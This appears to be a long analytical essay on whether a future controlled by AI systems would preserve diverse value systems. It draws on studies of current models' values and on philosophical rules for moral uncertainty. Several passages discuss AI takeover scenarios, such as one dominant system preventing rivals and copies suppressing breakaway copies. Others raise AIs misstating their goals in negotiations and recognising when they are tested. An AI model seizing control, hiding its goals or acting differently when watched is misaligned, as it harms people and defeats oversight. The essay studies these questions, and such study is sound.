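**One dominant system.** This is the case that premise 5 describes. Intuitively, one system will win if it gains power quickly compared with the time before a second power-seeking system appears. *The polarity problem* starts from this idea but treats it as too vague, and examines exactly which quantities decide the outcome and how. If one system does win, there is a single value system, which could be whatever the winner happened to acquire in training. The winner would have no rival to bargain with and could prevent new ones from arising.

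**Many copies of one model** would start with a single value system, even if no single machine were in charge. The copies would have different experiences, and if they kept learning, their values might drift apart. They could prevent this by regularly applying the same update to every copy. Beren compares a group of cooperating minds to a body, in which cells occasionally start reproducing for their own benefit and become a cancer. Copies that broke away would be a source of new values, but the others would have reason to suppress them, just as a body has reason to suppress a tumour.

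A population of models from five different developers has more than one independent draw of values, though shared data and methods may leave it with fewer than five. The models might also come into conflict. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically, and argues that aligning each system with its developer doesn't remove the risk. Developers could respond by making their separate systems compatible enough to avoid costly conflict, or by building a single system together.

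A single AI system carries less risk of conflict than several, but it gives only one chance of getting a bodhisattva. If bodhisattvas are as common among AI systems as among humans, five systems have about five times the expected value of one, so they are the better choice unless the chance that conflict destroys everything is above 80%. The single system becomes the better choice if conflict would be worse than an empty universe, as it might be if threats were carried out on a large scale. If the systems would be either all bodhisattvas or all rivals, extra systems add no expected value, and even a small risk of war favours the single system.

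**A competitive population that changes over time** is the only case with enough independent value systems to compare with humanity, but competition could eliminate most of them. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes the fear that AIs which can multiply quickly will compete until every value that doesn't help them compete is gone. Beren, who calls this kind of many-AI world "AI polytheism", replies that harsh competition in nature produces variety. Plankton live in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Biologists explain this with frequency-dependent selection, in which a species' advantage shrinks as it becomes common because others do better by specializing against it.

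He also argues that competition produces cooperation, because a group that works together defeats individuals who don't. Kindness, honour and punishment for cheats could all have arisen this way in humans, and he thinks AIs might invent something similar. But the argument may not hold for AIs. One AI might become stronger than all the others together. AIs might read one another's minds so well that they have no use for trust. They might be clever enough to calculate the best moment to betray a partner, whereas humans rely on rules such as "don't steal" because the calculation is too hard.

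The plankton show that competition can preserve many ways of surviving. But each species lasted by reproducing, and a million AIs could likewise have a million business strategies and a single aim, to make more AIs like themselves. Their cooperation might also have no moral value on most views, just as companies' reputations, alliances and agreements would have none in a universe with no people to benefit.

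In the powerholder model, the damage from competition depends on what happens to the easygoers, the AIs with modest wants. If they merely lose ground to more ambitious AIs, bodhisattvas are still half of the ambitious AIs, and 10,000 lines still achieve about 43%. If competition instead turns half of all AIs into rivals, the expected value falls to 0.02%, only twice that of one dominant system. The bodhisattvas may also lose ground, because resources they spend on flourishing beings are not available for growth. They could wait and spend everything once the competition was over, but nobody knows whether it would end.

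### The optimizer and the civilization

The paperclip maximizer, the standard picture of an unaligned AI, has a single goal, values the last unit of resources as much as the first, and cares equally about all places and times. An AI could lack any of these features without lacking the others. For example, an AI that got 99% of what it wanted from a few star systems would be an easygoer, and might sell its claim to the other galaxies for very little.

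Complexity alone doesn't help, though. An AI with twenty goals, none of them good, would fill the universe with twenty kinds of worthless things. A group of maximizers with different goals has the same problem, since a universe divided between paperclips, staples and drawing pins is as worthless as one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore applies even if real AIs are much more complicated than the maximizer. It relies only on the claim that training almost never produces an AI that cares about people in the right way.

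Barnett disputes that unaligned AIs would seize control. He thinks it more likely that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property instead, as he thinks genetically engineered humans would even if they were smarter than everyone else. These AIs would then probably benefit people through trade and specialization.

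If he is right, premise 5 is false as a claim about who controls resources. But a million AI citizens with separate bank accounts could still be copies of five models, so legal rights for AIs wouldn't guarantee diverse values. The more important effect on the hedge is that people would keep some property. If humans held only 1% of the distant galaxies, and half of that went to bodhisattvas, the future would achieve 0.5% of the possible value. That is ten times what five AI value systems would achieve at human rates if they controlled everything.

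The economist Robin Hanson defends the civilization picture on different grounds. According to Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Hanson claims that humans would design AIs, and AIs would evolve, to think and act roughly like humans, because they would have to fit into jobs and other social roles made for humans. He also claims that law and social incentives would restrain AIs, as they restrain us. Carlsmith notes that Hanson uses the first claim to answer people who ask whether he would accept agents that fill the universe with paperclips.

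This makes paperclip maximizers less likely, but it doesn't show that AIs would differ from one another. Employers choose bookkeepers for competence and reliability, and thousands of them might all choose the same model. Human bookkeepers do the same job yet spend their wages on very different things, because their values come from their families, religions and friends as well as from their work.

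Hanson could answer that AI cultures would supply this variety. In a dialogue that Lantz printed in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker named Robin, evidently Hanson, says that values have changed mainly because successful cultures persist, grow and attract imitators. He says that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows human values can vary enormously. Another speaker, Katja, thinks some core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, have changed much less. She suggests that AIs could have any values at all, while our biology limits ours.

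### Whether AIs could be more varied than people

Katja's point suggests that AIs could hold a wider range of moral views than humans, who all have similar brains and bodies and one evolutionary history. Barnett sees no reason to assume that human values are more "interesting" than AI values, and thinks AI values might be the more interesting ones even if AIs' motives seemed alien to us.

A wider range of values could make each AI less likely to have good ones. If good values are close to ordinary human ones, most of the added values would be far from the good ones. Shah's toy model illustrates this with an AI that draws from a million sets of values and humans who draw from a thousand. But if humans share a moral mistake, minds with a different history might be the only ones able to avoid it.

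In the earlier case, where all humans might share a mistake, human direction had an even chance of using half of the distant galaxies well, for an expected value of 25%. Suppose instead that AIs direct a tenth of the galaxies, that they all hold one value system, that their chance of being right is independent of ours, and that they don't trade with us. If value grows in proportion to resources, this raises the expected value only if the AIs have more than a 25% chance of being right. If value grows with the square root of resources, a chance of about 9% is enough.

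One independent AI value system can be a better hedge than another billion humans. This supports giving some AIs a share of resources alongside people, but not letting one AI take everything. The argument depends on the AIs being independent, and AIs that learned their ethics from human books may have inherited any moral mistake humans share.

### Whether merged goals keep the hedge

A diverse population of AIs might not stay diverse, because its members could agree to merge into one agent. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each will miss opportunities the other knows about. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company works for its benefit. Dai thinks merging might be much more attractive for two AIs, because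 they could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he predicts that AIs will coordinate far more easily than humans, and on a larger scale, perhaps by merging in this way.

Whether a merger keeps each party's share depends on how it combines their goals. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and has 99% of the bargaining power, while another wants staples and has 1%. Both value resources linearly. The obvious plan is to build a third AI that maximizes

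0.99 × (fraction of galaxies made into paperclips) + 0.01 × (fraction made into staples)

Each galaxy of paperclips adds 99 times as much to this total as a galaxy of staples. The third AI will therefore make only paperclips, and the staple AI will get nothing despite its 1% weight. Even with diminishing returns, where each side's value grows with the square root of its number of galaxies, the same weights give staples only about 0.01% of the galaxies.

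A staple AI that understood this would refuse to merge on those terms. It could ask for a fixed rule that reserves 1% of the galaxies for staples. The merged AI could also maximize the product of the paperclip fraction raised to the power 0.99 and the staple fraction raised to the power 0.01, which leads to exactly a 99-to-1 split. A third option is to pick one goal by lottery before the merger, with a 1% chance for staples. If each side's value is linear in its share of the galaxies, the lottery is worth as much to both sides as the split, but it leaves a future with only one goal.

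A merged AI can preserve the hedge in full, so a universe that appears to match premise 5 because one agent controls it may still serve many value systems. A merged AI can also do better than separate owners when the parties' goals don't compete much for the same resources. If one party wants only the Milky Way and another values every galaxy equally, even maximizing a simple weighted sum of their utilities can give each nearly everything it wants, and they don't have to bargain over every exchange.

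Parties with correct values might enter the merger from a weak position. If threats affect the negotiations, the parties that could do the most harm will get the most weight, and a merged AI could then apply those weights indefinitely. Beren is more hopeful about the terms. He expects that a large mind formed by voluntary mergers would need a story about shared values that most newcomers could accept, and suggests that something like liberalism might attract members this way. But an AI may also join because it has no better option, as a small company sometimes accepts a poor offer from a large one.

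Mergers may also be hard to arrange. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) doubts that an explicit utility function will fully describe the values of an AGI, an AI with general abilities like a person's. Without one, the parties would have no exact formula to combine. They might also be unable to verify what code and data the other side was using, so an AI could misstate its goals to get better terms. The same post considers this much cooperation unlikely while AIs are at roughly human level, partly because evolution strongly selected humans for understanding each other and developers will probably emphasize such skills less.

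These obstacles might delay mergers rather than prevent them. The timing matters for the hedge because an AI that merges early commits itself to the values it has then. If it would have reached the correct view after another thousand years of reflection, the merged AI will keep pursuing the earlier, mistaken values unless the agreement lets each party's goals change as its reasoning improves.

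## What tests show about the values of present AI models

Researchers have tested the language models that people use now, but nobody can yet test the AIs that might merge or divide up galaxies. Some researchers give models opinion surveys. Others make a model choose between two outcomes or two tasks, and a few record what a model does when it is free to do anything.

The hedge depends on how much AIs differ from one another compared with how much people do. A correlation of 0.8 between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two people would be on the same test, so the few studies that include both models and people are the most useful.

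### Models and people on the same scale

In the largest comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. A "value" here is a score on one of ten dimensions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as security, tradition, benevolence and stimulation (the desire for novelty). Each person or model is therefore a point in a ten-dimensional space. The answers are stated opinions and have no consequences.

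The study measures distance from the average human profile, with a baseline of 0.53 for people. The models it lists as closed-source averaged 0.98, and the open-source ones averaged 0.75. Nine of the twelve closed-source models most resembled the rarest of five human types, people who prize novelty, power and independence and make up about a tenth of survey respondents.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that advanced models share a narrow core of values. Their figures are better evidence that models differ from the average person than that models resemble one another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.51 from the average person and the Chinese model Doubao 1.5 is 0.54, so the two must be at least 0.97 apart, nearly twice the human baseline. The study also reports that 11 of 21 representative models varied less over repeated queries than the people of any country vary among themselves. But one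 person answering many times would presumably also vary less than a whole country.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, report a much starker contrast. They turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice on topics such as careers, marriage and money into 15,000 multiple-choice dilemmas, each with four options expressing different Schwartz values. Five American models, five Chinese models and 47 people living in the United States made the choices, and the researchers counted how often each model or person picked each value. The profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, while correlations between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

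Some of this contrast is an effect of sample size. Each person answered about 107 dilemmas, while most models answered all 15,000 in five different wordings. Over 107 dilemmas, someone who would choose security 10% of the time in the long run will typically miss that figure by about 3 percentage points by chance. For most models, the same error is a fraction of a point. If all 47 people had the same true profile, with the ten values typically about 3 points above or below 10%, their measured profiles would still correlate at only about 0.5. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, so some of the human disagreement is probably real, but we can't tell from the study how much.

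The profiles also record only totals. Two models that chose benevolence equally often, but in entirely different dilemmas, would look identical.

The average model's profile and the average person's also correlated at 0.99. This similarity does not show that the models' values are as diverse as people's. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer one option and 40 prefer another, while 100 models all prefer the first. A model agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time. The models are therefore more like people than people are like one another, even though no model prefers the second option.

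*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task that has little to do with morality. It compared the passages that 18 model configurations marked in 120 web documents with 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes. The median agreement between two models was 0.093, compared with 0.040 between two readers. Agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but only up to the level at which readers agree with one another. Still, 28 of the 153 pairs of models agreed less than readers do.

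An AI's similarity to the average person could even be a bad sign for the hedge, which relies on rare people. In the auction model, if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, an AI that chose as the average person does would resemble the other 9,999, so it would probably be an easygoer and leave the distant galaxies empty.

### Choosing between tasks and between outcomes

Huang and colleagues also gave their subjects a standard questionnaire about values. Models' answers correlated at only about 0.3 with their choices in the dilemmas, compared with about 0.4 for people. A model's account of its values is therefore a poor guide even to its choices in imaginary situations.

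In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers. Each model had to start on the task it picked, so its choices had a small consequence. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set based on real Quora questions. In another, they chose between two pieces of professional work from different sectors of the economy. A "preference" here is a stable disposition to choose some kinds of task over others, whether or not the model enjoys them.

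The models ranked types of question in similar orders, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. They preferred explaining concepts to giving ethical judgements or recommending products. Agreement about professional work was weaker, at roughly 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly below it. No people took these tests, and most people might also rather explain an idea than recommend a product, in which case a correlation of 0.79 would be unremarkable.

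Some of the shared preferences are odd enough that they still matter. The models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker. They also preferred questions that resembled their own free writing to nearly everything real users asked. Wang and colleagues argue that developers did not aim for many of these preferences and have no commercial reason to want them. If so, training at ten organizations had the same side effects. Shared unintended side effects are worse for the hedge than shared goals that developers chose, because they suggest that separate companies could also make the same mistake about deeper values.

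Asked to write about anything, the 20 models produced 400 essays, and another model labelled 336 of them "contemplative". Memory was the most common subject. The models differed more when the researchers gave them free time with web access and a computer. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while OpenAI's GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Of these tests, the free-time sessions come closest to showing what a model would do with resources of its own, but each session lasted at most ten turns, and a preference for drawing fractals is not a moral view.

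Wang and colleagues built on *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models only stated which outcome they preferred. The researchers used these choices to estimate a utility function for each model, which scores every outcome so that the model usually picks the higher-scoring one in a pair.

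More capable models made more coherent choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. More capable models also had more similar utility functions. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, shows models ranking outcomes nearly identically. Neither finding of similarity comes with a measure of how similar people's rankings would be.

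Values can be coherent and similar across models without being good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

Another result bears on whether AIs would be easygoers. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of a good, such as the number of lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted the scores very well. On such a curve, going from one unit to 1,000 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to a million. An AI that valued galaxies this way might accept little in exchange for distant ones. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Buchanan and Foster in which every model tested was averse to risk in economic settings, though to very different degrees. But rankings of earthly quantities are weak evidence of how an AI would value galaxies, and a logarithmic curve has no ceiling,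 so an AI with such values would always want more.

It is also unclear how much these rankings guide what models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their top-scoring outcome in more than 60% of open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models did better work when the incentive was an outcome they ranked highly rather than one they ranked low. Across 8,400 blind quality comparisons, the preferred incentives had no reliable effect. People usually try harder for outcomes they care greatly about. The models may have been trying their hardest already, or the scores may describe little more than how they answer forced choices.

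### Rivers, weavers and the missing baseline

The best-known claim that models are alike is about their writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

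Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison, because two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In their data, 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, but describe this as only a guide to the scale. Some of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

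The critics also re-examined the metaphors, using 750 new responses from 15 models. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest used many rarer images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The responses therefore had one dominant metaphor with many exceptions, rather than two clusters. The exceptions matter because a different prompt could bring them out, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting did raise the measured diversity.

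Neither team asked people for metaphors, and most people might also say that time is a river. *The One-Word Census* looks for exact matches among one-word answers from 105 models instead of using similarity scores, and compares the answers with those of a human population. It also cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers on creativity tests were far more alike than people's.

We could infer little about models' values even from perfect evidence of how similarly they write, because two people can use the same metaphor but vote for opposing parties, or share a moral view but write nothing alike. One result from Jiang and colleagues is more relevant. They collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers and found that people often disagreed about which was better. The automated scorers that developers use in training matched human ratings less well on the answers that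 divided people most. Training with these scorers could therefore favour one side of a disagreement without anyone having chosen that side.

### Four models, two verdicts

Huang and colleagues found that ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, made almost identical choices. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had already tested these four, with eight others from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found consistent differences between them (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025).

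The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They paired values at random and had other models write requests that forced a choice between them. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Claude 4 Opus then helped score each of the twelve responses from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. A "value" in this test is whatever a response puts first when two good aims conflict.

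In more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000 the disagreement extended across most of the models. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. On some other values, such as business effectiveness, models did not divide by company, but one model could still express the value 4.5 times as often as another.

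These numbers overstate how much models differ in ordinary use. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so it is easy to find at least one pair that disagrees. The rankings of values also come from the scenarios that provoked the most disagreement, which exaggerates the differences between models. Finally, a model from one of the four companies labelled the values, which could have biased the labels.

The two studies are compatible if models agree on most everyday dilemmas but disagree on close calls. In that case, the close calls may be more informative about the hedge. If Carlsmith's point about optimizers is right, agreement on advice to Reddit users is weak evidence that models would agree on what to do with galaxies.

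But some of the disagreement may not reflect values. OpenAI's five models, all trained to follow the same published rules, disagreed strongly with one another in over 26,000 scenarios, not counting near-duplicates. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues trace much of this to contradictions and gaps in the rules. Where the rules give no clear answer, the models respond differently. Clearer rules would probably remove some of these differences, and a company that wanted its models to differ could leave the gaps.

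### When a change of wording changes the value

A test can't count value systems reliably if a model's apparent values change when the question changes slightly. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models World Values Survey questions in three languages and compared their answers with those of people in five countries. The results depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and on whether the researcher took its single most likely answer or sampled many. Some set-ups overstated how similar models were to people, and others understated it. He recommends letting models reason first and collecting dozens of samples for each question.

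Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that scores changed significantly on eight of the ten Schwartz values when a prompt described pressure from social norms, and on six when it described pressure from a social hierarchy. Scores for universalism and benevolence changed least, while those for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most.

Other studies found models more consistent than this. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave 43 models a survey of American voters under five alternative framings. One framing dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter, and another asked the model to answer as a language model. Models that took a stance on most questions leaned the same way under all five. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found that answers were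 fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations. They were less consistent on controversial subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. This is unfortunate for the hedge because the controversial subjects are where moral views differ.

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that the framing and order of questions change human survey answers too. But when a person answers two versions of a question differently, we can usually assume that the same values lie behind both answers, because we can also see how the person behaves outside the survey, such as how they treat their children and use their money. Researchers have little comparable evidence for a chatbot, whose behaviour mostly consists of responses to prompts.

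Because models are sensitive to prompts, copies of one model might also hold different values if different people instructed them. In a related test by Huang and colleagues, four models could pick out the option that expressed a given value about 89% of the time, but they did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held that value. So a model can represent many value systems on request. In the powerholder model, though, nobody would be left to instruct an AI that took control, and it would use the galaxies according to its default values.

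### From chatbots to powerholders

Even on the most favourable reading of these tests, AIs have few value systems compared with humans. If all 106 models in the largest study had fully independent values, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva and the same chance of being a rival, a future they shared would achieve about 1% of the possible value. The figure for 10,000 independent people with the same odds is 43%. If the 106 models all had the same value system, their figure would fall to 0.01%. The similarity of present models matters a great deal within that range, but it could matter much more whether an AI is more likely than a person to have good values, which tests of similarity can't settle.

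We should expect chatbots to give similar answers even if their underlying goals differ. Developers train them to be polite, helpful and inoffensive, and most of these tests consist of questions to which a polite assistant has a standard reply. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the goals are alike. If chatbots would give similar answers 90% of the time with alike goals and 80% of the time with different goals, then similar answers raise the probability that the goals are alike only from 50% to 53%. These percentages are invented, but similar answers will be weak evidence of similar goals whenever training in politeness alone could explain them.

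The same reasoning applies to reassuring answers. Models often recognize that they are being tested. Wang and colleagues think this is less of a problem for their results than for most evaluations, since the models had to work on the tasks they chose and it was hard to tell which choice a tester would want. A survey question about benevolence requires no such work, and the answer a tester would want is obvious.

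The strongest evidence for future uniformity is that models have been growing more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences in forced choices, and agreement about which passages to highlight roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026 models. Wang and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in professional tasks, where models tended to agree with others of similar strength.

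Extending the trend to AIs that could take over the world assumes that whatever makes models alike now will keep doing so. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the main cause is overlap in training text. If later training relies more on automated environments, as Davidson expects, that text will have less influence, and the similarity of models' values will depend more on how similar the environments are.

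## A single agent that divides its resources among moral views

An AI that took control of everything might still be unsure what is good. It could use some galaxies as one moral view recommends and the rest as another does, instead of staking the whole future on one goal as Premise 5 assumes. Dividing resources this way could give a universe with one ruler much of the hedge that a pluralistic future provides.

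Dividing resources among moral views works only if the AI wants to do what is right, which a paperclip maximizer doesn't. The AI would also need a rule for acting on its moral uncertainty. Philosophers have proposed several, and only some of them would lead it to divide its resources.

### Five rules for 100 units

Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, 60% credence in view A and 40% in view B. The views call for incompatible projects, and each view's projects have no value according to the other. The table shows how many units go to A. In the middle column, value is linear in units on both views. In the last column, value on A grows with the square root of its units, while value on B stays linear. For rules that compare the views, assume that having all 100 units matters equally on each.

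| Rule | Both views linear | A has diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest view | 100 | 100 |
| Maximize expected moral value | 100 | 56 |
| Moral parliament | 60 or 100 | Between 36 and 60 |
| Bargaining, with a lottery if talks fail | 60 on average | 50 |
| Property in proportion to credence | 60 | 60 |

The simplest rule, which Newberry and Ord (2021) call My Favourite Theory in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, is to follow the view with the highest credence. It gives A everything in both columns, so premise 5 would be true of an AI that used it. The rule depends on how we count theories, and it ignores what is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine someone with 51% credence in a theory on which an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49% in a theory on which it is enormously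 worse. My Favourite Theory still recommends the act.

Maximizing expected moral value takes the stakes into account, but it concentrates resources whenever value is linear in resources. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives the example of a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Suppose that, under each theory, a dollar for its favoured cause is worth five dollars for the other. For every $100 she gives, health alone scores 340 in expectation, a 60/40 split scores 308, and future generations alone score 260.

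She should therefore give everything to health. If the stakes were more than 1.5 times as high on the other theory, she should give everything to future generations. A small change in how she compares the theories can move the whole budget from one cause to the other.

The main objection to this rule is that a theory can determine what an agent does even if the agent gives it only a tiny credence. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But there are about 10¹⁹ insects, over a billion times as many as humans, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to them. An AI that reasoned this way could devote the universe's resources to a view it was almost certain was false.

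### Delegates, bargainers and owners

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2006 and developed the idea with Ord. The agent imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, lets them negotiate, and does what they vote for. Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. The view she finds most likely, with 40% credence, counts only human welfare and favors the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The delegates for her other views all oppose the pie, and those for one view with 10% credence also object to the linguine with clams. The delegates would probably settle on lentil curry, which few would choose first but none would strongly oppose.

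Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, because under majority rule 60 of 100 delegates could ignore the other 40. The agent then takes the option with the most votes, without holding a lottery.

In the table's last column, A's delegates value a 60% chance of 100 units the same as a certain 36, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. B's delegates will accept any deal that gives A at most 60, so both sides gain from a compromise that gives A between 36 and 60 units. When both views are linear, the delegates gain nothing from a 60/40 split. If they don't agree on one, each delegate votes for their own view and A gets all 100 units.

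The rule works only if the delegates are wrong about how the vote will be decided. Newberry and Ord consider this harmless because the delegates are imaginary. They are more troubled by inconsistent choices. With three views of equal credence, two-thirds of the delegates can prefer option 1 to option 2, two-thirds can prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds can prefer 3 to 1. An agent that makes such decisions one at a time may make a sequence of choices that is worse on every view than another available sequence. Considering a lifetime's choices together would avoid this, but it is impractical for a person. An AI dividing the universe in one settlement might come closer to doing this.

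Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use bargaining theory instead of a vote. Their agent weights the Nash solution by credence and picks the option that maximizes

(A's gain)^0.6 × (B's gain)^0.4

where each gain is the improvement over what would happen if talks failed. If both views are linear and each would otherwise get nothing, the product is largest when A has 60 units and B has 40. A lottery as the fallback gives the same answer. But Lloyd points out that caution is penalized. With a lottery as the fallback, A's bargainer gets only about 50 units in the last column, because someone who fears losing everything will accept a worse deal.

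The bargaining rule also doesn't guarantee a split. If value is linear in resources, the rule ranks a 60/40 division of the 100 units equal to a weighted coin toss for all of them. An AI could follow the rule and still produce a single-goal future. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this counts against the rule, since people who want to split a charity budget usually wouldn't be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum.

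They also object that the answer changes with how we group decisions. Jenny, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. The donation matters far more on the utilitarian view, and the killing matters far more on the common-sense view. If she applies the rule to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 out of 10 on both views. If she applies it to both decisions together, she lets two die and funds extinction prevention, which scores 9 on both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that maximizing expected moral value is better.

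Lloyd's own proposal comes closest to reproducing a pluralistic future inside one agent. The agent imagines an owner for each moral view, gives each owner resources in proportion to its credence in that view, and uses the resources as the owners would after trading with one another. In the example, A's owner spends 60 units and B's owner spends 40, regardless of either view's attitude to risk. When the agent can't divide something, the owners hold lottery tickets for it in the same proportions.

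The imaginary owners can also gain from exchange. In another of Lloyd's cases, Kathleen has to choose a career and decide where to donate. One of her moral theories gives most weight to more climate research and the other to global health donations. The owner representing the health theory can therefore sell some of Kathleen's working hours to the owner representing the climate theory for money, so that she does more research but gives everything she earns to health charities.

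Critics can object that the rule ignores how much is at stake under each theory. If the agent moves its 40% credence from B to a theory that ranks everything the same way but makes every choice a hundred times as important, the new theory still gets 40 units. Lloyd replies that comparing stakes between moral theories makes no sense. An AI that disagreed would have a reason to abandon proportional shares.

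### Splitting in philanthropy

In philanthropy, worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several sets of moral and factual assumptions instead of spending it all on the one that looks best. Its best-known advocate is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose 2016 and 2018 blog posts, Lloyd notes, anticipated some of Lloyd's ideas. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explored a similar scheme, in which representatives of each moral theory receive resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory and then bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like proportional splitting, although earlier accounts of moral uncertainty do not support it.

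The intuition that an agent should split its resources proportionally among moral views might just reflect a habit of spreading resources across whatever options are available. Lloyd cites evidence that investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds often do the reverse. He replies that his intuition for splitting resources among moral views survives reflection much better than any intuition for splitting investments, but this is weak evidence if the same habit produces both intuitions.

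A foundation that divides its money badly among moral views risks less than an AI that controls all resources. The foundation can look at what other donors fund before it decides, they may fund what it overlooks, and it can change its grants the next year. The AI has only its own credences to go on, and nobody else will support what it leaves out.

### One divided agent and many separate ones

Trade between views inside one agent can do as much as trade between people. In the powerholder model, bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 10,000 and everyone else has modest wants. A single AI could have the same mixture in its credences: 0.01% in the correct linear view, 0.01% in a rival linear view, and the rest in views that the Milky Way could satisfy. Under Lloyd's rule, the AI would trade the modest views' claims to distant galaxies for more security near home. The correct view would end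 up with about half of the distant galaxies, as it would with a million human powerholders. If the AI followed its favourite theory, it would leave those galaxies empty.

This result depends on the AI giving the correct view 0.01% credence. If the AI never thinks of that view, or rules it out completely, the view gets no resources. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI has the credences above and a 70% chance that it gives the correct view none. The expected value is then 15%, compared with 9% for 1,000 human powerholders and 43% for 10,000. Running more copies of the AI wouldn't raise the 30%, whereas people who formed their values separately need not all miss the same view.

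An AI may also become overconfident. If reflection raised its credence in A from 60% to 99%, B's share would shrink from 40 units to one, and if B was the correct view, most of the hedge would be lost. Lloyd accepts this consequence even when the imaginary owners have made contracts. If B's owner gives up 20 units now in return for 20 later, and the agent loses most of its confidence in B in the meantime, Lloyd thinks B's claim should shrink, because the agent's past credences shouldn't bind it. That seems reasonable for a person who changes her mind, but in a pluralistic future, someone who still believes B keeps her galaxies even if everyone else decides she is wrong.

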